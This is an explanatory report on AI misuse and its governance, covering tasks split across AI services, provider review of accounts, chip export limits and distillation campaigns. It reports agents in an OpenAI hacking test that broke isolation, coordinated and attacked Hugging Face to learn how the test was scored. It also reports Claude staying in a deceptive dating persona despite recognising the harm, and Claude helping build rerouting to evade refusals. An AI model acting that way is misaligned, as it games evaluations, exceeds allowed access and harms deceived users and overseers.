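Even a reviewer who saw the complete plan might not have recognised GTG-1002 as an attack. The canal requests plainly make an essay when read together, but an authorised security test and a real intrusion can consist of much the same work. A reviewer who accepted the attackers' story could therefore have read every task and concluded that the project was legitimate. A test differs from an intrusion because the owner of the network has agreed to it, and that agreement exists outside the conversation with the AI system.

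The attackers' accounts, network and targets might still have raised doubts. A genuine testing firm would have little reason to hide behind many accounts and a disguised network, and few firms serve some 30 large companies and government agencies in several countries at once. A provider could also ask for proof, such as a contract with the network's owner, before it allowed certain kinds of work. Documents are easier to check than a user's intentions, but requiring them would delay honest testers and might shut out independent researchers who look for weaknesses without a contract.

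A rule triggered by a user's forbidden purpose would not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because nobody had asked for the attack. OpenAI's staff had set a test of its models' hacking abilities, during which agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. One agent had earlier assigned work to hundreds of others, and the agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, which were not quite complete. OpenAI called the models' actions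 unintended. California's civil suit over the incident concerns the developer's conduct. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP.

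## Tasks spread over several AI services and what each provider can see

Anthropic could reconstruct the GTG-1002 campaign because so much of the work passed through Claude. Someone who divides a project among several companies' models leaves each company with less to examine. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

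Most of the evidence again comes from the companies, so the published cases show what each provider sees of a divided project, but not how common such projects are.

### Dating apps, a research platform and two influence operations

In April 2026 Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks Claude handled about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and reassure users. An image-editing model made pictures for the profiles.

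Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. The company behind the image model presumably saw even less, perhaps only requests for portraits. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm, but Claude continued in character. A closer review of conversations might therefore have revealed the problem sooner, even without the other companies' records.

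The studio may have divided the work for reasons other than hiding it. Claude does not generate images, so a legitimate app with the same features would also have needed a second model. Using several providers, like dividing a task among agents, is weak evidence of a bad purpose.

In the second case, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application, because the proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had deliberately built it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. They also reached Claude through a service with "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store what customers send.

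Anthropic could see the blocked request and, after an investigation, the rerouting arrangement behind it. The competitor presumably received such requests with no sign that Claude would have refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for a new version of the rerouting, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can help develop vaccines.

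AI companies can learn from each other's reports on influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had stopped the year before, a connection OpenAI made only after reading Anthropic's public report. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) treats this as a sign that the actor was using both companies' tools. The dates also fit an actor who moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT.

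In the other operation, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about someone who had returned to misusing ChatGPT. Anthropic then found an account in Kenya that produced political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. The same person used the same procedure to advertise shops, so a reviewer who saw only the procedure's general pattern could have mistaken the political work for marketing.

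Companies are less certain about what happens after a user leaves their service. Anthropic found a fake-news operation in Bangladesh that used Claude to write instructions for making images, and concluded that the instructions "probably" went to other companies' models. OpenAI banned accounts that had asked ChatGPT about automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but could not confirm whether the users did so.

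### Five levels of review

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that defences which consider a user's whole history show promise where checks of single requests fail.

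A company can judge use at several levels, including a user's history. Each higher level requires the company to store more data, know more about its customers or share more information with others.

| Level | Stored data | Identity checks | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | None beyond the request itself | None | None |
| Conversation | The messages so far | None | None |
| Account | Earlier conversations, or a summary of them | An account that stays with one user | None |
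| Linked accounts | Histories, with payment and connection records | Evidence of who controls each account | Often with resellers |
| Several companies | Records that the companies can match | Details that identify the same customer to each company | Between companies, or through a central body |

Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work among later, smaller sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also spread its work over many sessions, so that none of them revealed the group's full intent. Reviewing whole conversations instead of single requests would have missed that intent too.

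A reviewer who looks at the whole account can compare those sessions. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour because much of the misuse it finds involves tasks that honest customers also request, such as translating texts and modifying code. Comparing sessions requires stored histories, which a zero-retention service does not keep. It also assumes that one account belongs to one person, and Anthropic's cases show several ways that can be wrong.

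The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a reviewer who treated its traffic as one person's work would have mixed up their projects. A French-speaking hacker worked for a month with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. His attacks appeared in those customers' histories, so a ban based on the history alone would have punished the victims. Brown and colleagues assume a stable account in their tests and acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to escape this kind of defence.

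Companies can respond to account rotation by looking for links between accounts. OpenAI found a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each kept to one kind of task, such as adapting browser extensions or setting up private networks. Viewed individually, the accounts could have belonged to programmers with different specialities. But many were active during the same narrow periods, and their activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that a security company had described.

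Identity checks make such links easier to establish. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. But a verified company may still be acting for someone else. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), a restricted Chinese parent company can legally obtain American AI services through a subsidiary in Singapore. Providers also set their own rules about whom to serve. For example, Google permits use in Hong Kong, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it, so a customer refused by one provider may be able to use another. The Atlantic Council wants every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose who owns it.

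Only review across companies could bring together all the parts of the dating operation. Such review now depends mainly on published reports and voluntary tips. Companies can exchange a good deal without showing each other any conversations, and Anthropic already shares indicators of compromise with industry partners. These indicators help when the actor reuses something recognisable, such as a web domain. If the accounts have no such detail in common, companies would have to compare the content of customers' work, including that of many who have done nothing wrong, to discover that two harmless-looking tasks belong together.

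### Criminal liability after a task is divided

Dividing a project among AI services does not make a crime lawful. Criminal courts judge a person's whole course of conduct, including their intent. If the dating studio defrauded its users, it committed fraud regardless of how many models it used.

A cash deposit below the limit is exempt from the currency report, but dividing a fraud into 40 AI requests creates no similar exemption. Fraud is illegal however many requests it involves, so a court can convict without a rule for adding them together.

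The same reasoning applies to an AI company's own policy. Once Anthropic understood what the studio was doing, it banned the accounts, although the individual conversations had looked ordinary. Splitting a task makes refusal and discovery less likely, and it can also make a crime harder to prove. Investigators may need records from several companies and evidence linking them all to the same person. If one provider stored nothing, they have to find the missing part elsewhere, perhaps on the suspect's computer.

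Liability therefore helps most when investigators can identify the person responsible, a court can reach them and the victims can be compensated. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to a digital advertising agency in France. If the agency broke the law, French authorities can investigate its staff, clients and bank account. The risk of prosecution may also deter such a firm from taking the work.

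The studio in China is much further from the courts of its mostly American targets. The Mali case is harder because the customer was the state itself. Anthropic says a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. The conduct may well have been illegal, but a prosecutor would have had to act against the state's own intelligence service.

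Some harm is also irreversible. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, an attack that Brown and colleagues say left one person dead and seven injured. His questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Even a reviewer who had read all his questions together might not have foreseen an attack.

Criminal law can act before harm occurs, since it often punishes attempts and conspiracies. But someone has to discover the preparations first, and splitting a task across services makes that harder. A use-based rule against fraud can still achieve much of its purpose if it takes effect late. Against a weapon that could kill many people, or a government that ignores its own courts, a use-based rule depends almost entirely on early detection, and a later criminal case does little to help.

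### Who has to look

No law in force seems to expressly require an AI company to review use across accounts, let alone across companies, although the evidence is incomplete. Ansari compared the compute rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none attached a duty to inference, when people use a model. Of the three, only the European rules are now binding law.

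Ansari's comparison covers only rules with compute thresholds, so such a duty could exist in another kind of law. A general duty might also have some of the same effect. For example, a developer might review linked accounts as one way to meet the EU AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks. However, the Act does not prescribe this method, and the developer still would not see traffic on other developers' services.

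Banks must by law report suspicious patterns to a central bureau, whereas AI companies review accounts voluntarily. An AI company that reviews accounts carefully pays for the work itself and may lose customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Voluntary review is therefore least reliable at the companies a determined actor would choose.

Technology is not the main obstacle to a legal duty. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and 15 already rest on technology in commercial use. They might still fail against a serious attempt to defeat them, and Ansari rated none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI service itself. He also found that the legal basis for monitoring inference lags behind the technology, partly because of privacy.

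### Privacy and false alarms

A rule that requires companies to review what people ask AI systems affects the privacy of everyone who uses them, while a rule on training compute affects that of a few large developers. Reviewing requests also requires stored records, which governments could later demand or thieves could steal. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want a provider that keeps no records, but the same service can protect someone who is avoiding a safeguard, as the research platform shows.

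Anthropic's own report shows how much a provider can learn. It describes the internal documents, employers and unpublished research of the people it investigated, and notes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" useful to people who defend against biological threats. Anthropic presents this as a benefit to public safety, and in some cases it surely is, but a scientist whose work is lawful may disagree.

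When a company links accounts, it also searches work unrelated to its suspicion. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for armed drones, and found that eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Those accounts did belong to the same group, but a shared university network or payment card could connect hundreds of people who barely know each other, so one mistaken flag could lead a company to examine or ban all of them.

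Mistaken flags would be common even with a very accurate method, because forbidden projects are rare. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people with a forbidden project. If the company correctly flags 95 of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 9,999 honest customers, and fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. The company can use such flags to decide which accounts to investigate, but it can't reasonably ban people on that basis alone.

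The investigator's decision is also difficult, for example in biology. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served a harmful purpose as well as a beneficial one. Anthropic concludes that in fields like this "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent.

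Its preferred solution is to offer the most powerful biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. That would reduce the need to guess intentions from requests, and established laboratories would face fewer wrongful refusals. But it would burden independent scientists and those at little-known institutions, and it would exclude people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, whatever they are working on. A respectable employer also doesn't guarantee that a user's work is safe. One researcher in Anthropic's cases planned potentially dangerous influenza experiments from what the company calls a credible institution.

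These drawbacks would be easier to justify if the closest review applied only to the few subjects where a mistake could kill many people. A company could check identities and keep longer histories for advanced work on dangerous viruses, and not do so for most other customers. The rule would miss more frauds and influence campaigns, but enforcement after the fact is a better substitute for prevention in those cases than in ones where many people could die.

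### Open-weight models on private computers

When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider receives the requests, so no company can examine the conversation, keep a history or compare it with others. Ansari treats such private use as a gap in what commercial providers can monitor. He adds that users can remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further.

The builder of the surveillance platform in Mali used Claude to design and program it, but the finished platform ran on models installed on the customer's premises. Anthropic banned the account and ended its part in the design work, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the deployed system. A military researcher in China similarly used Claude to write software for selecting air-defence targets, and connected it to a model on an internal network.

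In both cases the actor still used a hosted model for the engineering, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice. Pushing people away from the best hosted models can also reduce the help they receive. The influenza researcher did all the work on two of Anthropic's weaker models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of request, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. That advantage lasts only while the models people can run privately remain clearly worse at the difficult parts of a project.

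## AI chips designed to stay below export limits

A developer can avoid AI providers by training or running models on its own computers, but it still needs chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese military development. This is a capability-based rule for hardware, and it applies to chips based on their published performance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded by openly and legally selling versions to China that the limits didn't cover.

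### A limit with two tests

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out the first criteria in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). One test multiplied the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation to give a processing score. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The other test measured how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Connection speed matters because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging data.

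A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, reached both, with a score of 4,992 and a 600 GB/s link. The government had deliberately set the limits close to the A100's specifications. It told Nvidia about the two tests in August 2022, six weeks before it published the rule, and the company described the thresholds as "roughly equivalent to the A100", according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

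By November Chinese companies were advertising a replacement, the A800. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported from a distributor's website that its link ran at 400 GB/s. The processing score stayed the same. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Programmability mattered because the rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, but not chips with a permanently slower link.

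Nvidia altered its next chip, the H100, in the same way and renamed it the H800 for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2023). The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but its slower link kept it outside the rule. The rule did not cover any chip with a 400 GB/s link, however high its processing score.

### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security later learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as useful for training AI as the controlled ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, therefore removed the connection test. Any chip intended for data centres now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more.

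The revision also added performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in guidance that this test was meant to prevent future workarounds. Without it, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into smaller chips and sell more of them. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be about 6.0, so the new rule would cover it. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248 and fall below the threshold, although the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

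For certain chips below these limits, the exporter must notify the Bureau before selling to China, and officials have 25 days to object. Notice is required for chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 criteria | Licence for China, 2023 criteria |
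|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

### The H20 and the H200

Reports of Nvidia's H20 appeared in November 2023, before the revised rule took effect. The chip's score was 32 points below the level that would have required even a notice. This time Nvidia gave up most of the H100's processing power but restored the fast link, since the revised rule no longer counted link speed.

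The H20 could also read its memory faster than the H100. When a chip runs a trained model, which is called inference, it has to read the model's parameters repeatedly to produce an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 2023 criteria identified training chips reasonably well but missed much of what made the H20 useful for inference.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, which restored a limit on connection speed that the government had removed in 2023. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Meanwhile, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

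The H200 is different because Nvidia did not design it to stay below any limit. It has the H100's processing power and faster memory. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month the Bureau began to consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 still needs a licence, but it can now get one even though its processing score is more than three times the 2023 limit.

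### Why weaker chips can train a large model

A licence test applied to each chip doesn't limit how many chips a customer can buy. About seven H20s have the same peak processing power as one H100. Developers already divide training among thousands of chips, and with weaker chips they would divide it among more. The Bureau acknowledged in 2023 that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems on some of the less powerful chips.

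A slower link makes pooling chips less efficient. Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted by Lee, considered the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. But cutting the link speed by a third slows training by less than a third, because only the data exchange takes longer. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds of calculation, followed by two seconds of data exchange at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s, the exchange takes three seconds, so the step takes 13 seconds instead of 12. The delay is even smaller if the chips can calculate while the data is moving.

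In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, which were designed to stay below export limits. The training used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped calculation with communication and limited how much data the servers had to exchange. V3 performed about as well as some leading American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, so the chips may not explain all of that result.

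The 2022 controls also include an aggregation rule for hardware, which requires a licence for items that will go into a supercomputer in China. JD Supra defines a supercomputer under the rule as a system with a combined capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 × 10^15 operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule applies only if the exporter knows where the chips are going. One company told the Bureau that a customer could buy a smaller system and quietly upgrade it later with parts from another supplier. The Bureau replied that exporters had to assess the information they received in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect a statement from every computer user in China.

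Customers can also use chips without importing them. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were running data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to more countries and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but only asked the public how it might write a rule for computing power rented over the internet.

### Did the controls work anyway?

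DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against the current limits than it first appears, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until the 2023 revision. The training run shows what the gap in the first rule allowed. It also shows that the revision came too late for chips already in Chinese data centres, which remain useful for years.

To match the peak processing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a company would need about 13,700 H20s. It would also need more servers, electricity and networking equipment, and would probably lose more time to communication between chips. A rich company could afford this, but it would get much less training for its money than with H100s. The 2023 revision therefore made pooling chips considerably more expensive, which the 2022 rule had hardly done.

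DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had reason to emphasise the difficulty, since it made the company's results more impressive. But his engineers' work to reduce communication between chips supports his claim, because a company with unlimited H100s would have had less reason to do that work.

The controls failed if their purpose was to prevent China from training any strong model, but they probably had some success if it was to make each model cost more and limit how many China could train. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted access to chips. The controls also encouraged more efficient training methods, which other developers can copy and which make every later hardware limit less restrictive.

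### Linked computers in the 1990s

Pooling defeated an earlier American control more completely. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of individual computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 exporters needed a licence to send a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, or one above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer there. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives these limits.

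Meanwhile, researchers and companies were linking ordinary computers into clusters. In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit. The government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, still less than half of what a cluster could do. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective because they applied to individual machines. Its report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the restricted countries.

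Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build because, without the right software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A weapons programme also needed more than computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which few countries have.

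The advisers considered counting a computer's processors, measuring its power use or running a standard speed test. All three would still have rated one machine at a time, and GAO found that none would solve the problem of clusters. Another proposal would have rated a computer by the number of processors it could hold rather than the number it was sold with. That would have covered later upgrades, but customers could still have linked several machines. Raising the limit to the performance clusters could achieve would have made the rule consistent, but it would also have removed much of the control.

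The limit kept rising. In January 2002 it went from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) listed three conditions for effective controls. Some important military problems must require powerful computers, countries of concern must be able to use them, and the machines must have features that make control possible. Clusters of ordinary computers undermined the last condition. AI chips still meet it better than ordinary computers do, because few companies make them and a large training run needs thousands. But consumer products are also reaching the export limits. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics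 card for video games, has a processing score of about 5,300, above the 2023 limit.

### Precise limits and vague ones

Nvidia had the A800 on the market about ten weeks after the government's letter and one month after the public rule. The rule change that closed this gap took effect a year later. Nvidia then took weeks to redesign its chip as the H20, and the government took about 17 months to require a licence for it. Engineers can see from a published limit exactly what to design for, while officials must first find out that the new chip matters and then agree on a response.

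Regulators can act faster by consulting less, but mistakes become more likely. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the 2022 rule without first asking for public comments, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Companies and others then raised 78 topics. Complexity remained a problem, and in February 2025 the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for AI chips a month after the previous change.

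A vaguer rule is harder to design around, but honest exporters have trouble applying it. The 2022 controls included a catch-all for other products that matched the performance of restricted chips or computers. Exporters complained they might be unable to apply it, and in 2023 the Bureau replaced it with additions to nine named product categories. One company estimated the controls as a whole affected tens of millions of items, each needing analysis or other handling. Another commenter warned that small firms would stop legal exports because they couldn't tell what the rules covered.

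The government can also send an order to one company about one product, as it did in August 2022 and April 2025. Such an order can cover a chip just below the published limit without affecting other exporters. But the company can't plan for it. Nvidia expected the April 2025 order, which covered its H20 chip, to cost it about $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The notice requirement is a better compromise, because officials can examine a chip near the limit before it is sold. The H20 fell just below the notice range, so the range was probably too narrow. Extending it downwards would create more paperwork, but sales of a harmless chip would usually be delayed by 25 days rather than blocked.

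## Distillation campaigns against US AI companies

Export controls limit the chips on which a Chinese company can train a model. Through distillation, the company can train a student model on the answers of a model that an American developer has already trained. The student can gain some of its teacher's ability without the chips used to train the teacher. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current export controls do not cover distillation.

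American AI companies forbid customers to distill their leading models, but only in their terms of service. A gap in a capability-based rule about chips therefore has to be closed by a use-based rule, which depends on what a customer intends to do with a model's answers. The companies say distillers have responded by splitting their requests across thousands of accounts.

### How a student learns from a teacher

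A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the classic form of distillation, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set out in 2015, the student model's developer has all of the teacher model's probabilities and trains the student to produce similar ones. These probabilities are useful because they also show how much probability the teacher gave to the answers it did not choose, as the blog Deep Learning With The Wolf explains.

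If p(y) is the teacher's probability for token y, and q(y) is the student's, the standard loss at one position in the text is

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Training tries to make L as small as possible, and it reaches its minimum when q equals p. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, with a setting called the temperature, so that the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices.

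Suppose the text so far is "The canal declined because of the". The teacher gives "railway" a probability of 0.6, "tolls" 0.3 and "drought" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is about 1.12, using natural logarithms, and the lowest possible value is about 0.90. Training would reduce the student's probability for "drought" and raise the other two.

Customers of a commercial AI service usually get only the finished text, not the probabilities behind it. If the teacher wrote "railway", the loss at that position is −log q("railway"), and the student learns nothing from that answer about how likely "tolls" was. But if the developer asked the teacher the same question thousands of times, "tolls" would appear in about 30% of the answers, and the average loss would approach the loss computed from the full probabilities. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation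 less efficient but doesn't prevent it. In practice, a developer collects answers to many different prompts and relies on the student to generalise.

A student model can also learn from a teacher model without imitating it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student's own attempts. Grading is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. The student may then find solutions that the teacher never wrote.

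Skills with visible steps, such as coding and mathematics, are probably the easiest to copy. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that transcripts of Claude's reasoning are the most valuable data for this purpose. The student learns much less about subjects that the prompts leave out. Its developer also never sees the teacher's parameters. The student must be capable enough to use the material. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and do not always improve the student.

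### What the student's training compute leaves out

CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first allegations at 150 to 400 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A student model with 40 billion parameters could therefore train on 400 billion tokens using about 10^23 FLOP (6 × 4 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^11), or 1% of the EU's threshold.

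The student would first need training on ordinary text to benefit from distillation. But if the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, the student would draw on a computation a thousand times larger than the distillation itself. Generating the teacher's answers also takes computation, which runs on its provider's servers. A count of the operations in the student's own training run includes neither the teacher's training nor the generation of its answers, although EU guidelines and a New York law each try to address part of the problem.

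### About 670 exchanges per account

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate share | What the requests concentrated on |
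|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, tool use and the direction of agents |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. In June, Anthropic told two US senators about a larger campaign by people linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer may send that many in a morning, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also block many paying customers.

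Distillation is also hard to recognize from the content of a single request. Anthropic gave an example, similar to prompts it had seen, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst could write the same prompt. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

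This is a splitting failure like the one in the canal essay, but on a larger scale. The pupil needed only four requests, while a developer who wants to improve a large model through distillation may need billions of tokens. A provider that knew which accounts belonged together could add up their tokens and apply a rule close to the one banks use to aggregate dollars. But linking the accounts is difficult. Anthropic says that the companies bought access through resellers, and that one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

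Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It had matched request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records.

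### Accusations from other companies and the government

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

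On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed memorandum NSTM-4. CNAS quotes the memorandum as finding that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading American models. Kratsios said the government would help companies defend themselves and hold the foreign entities accountable. The Associated Press's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) noted that China was narrowing the gap with the United States in AI.

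In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The compute count leaves out the distilled data in the same way.

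The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, but parts of their evidence are confusing. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Those American models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (early 2025) came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but GPT-5's public release would still fall after the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so not every case they counted involved access to a closed model.

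### How much of the rivals' progress came from copying

DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. It told the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-generated text. CNAS quotes a Chinese researcher, Wang Xiang of Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

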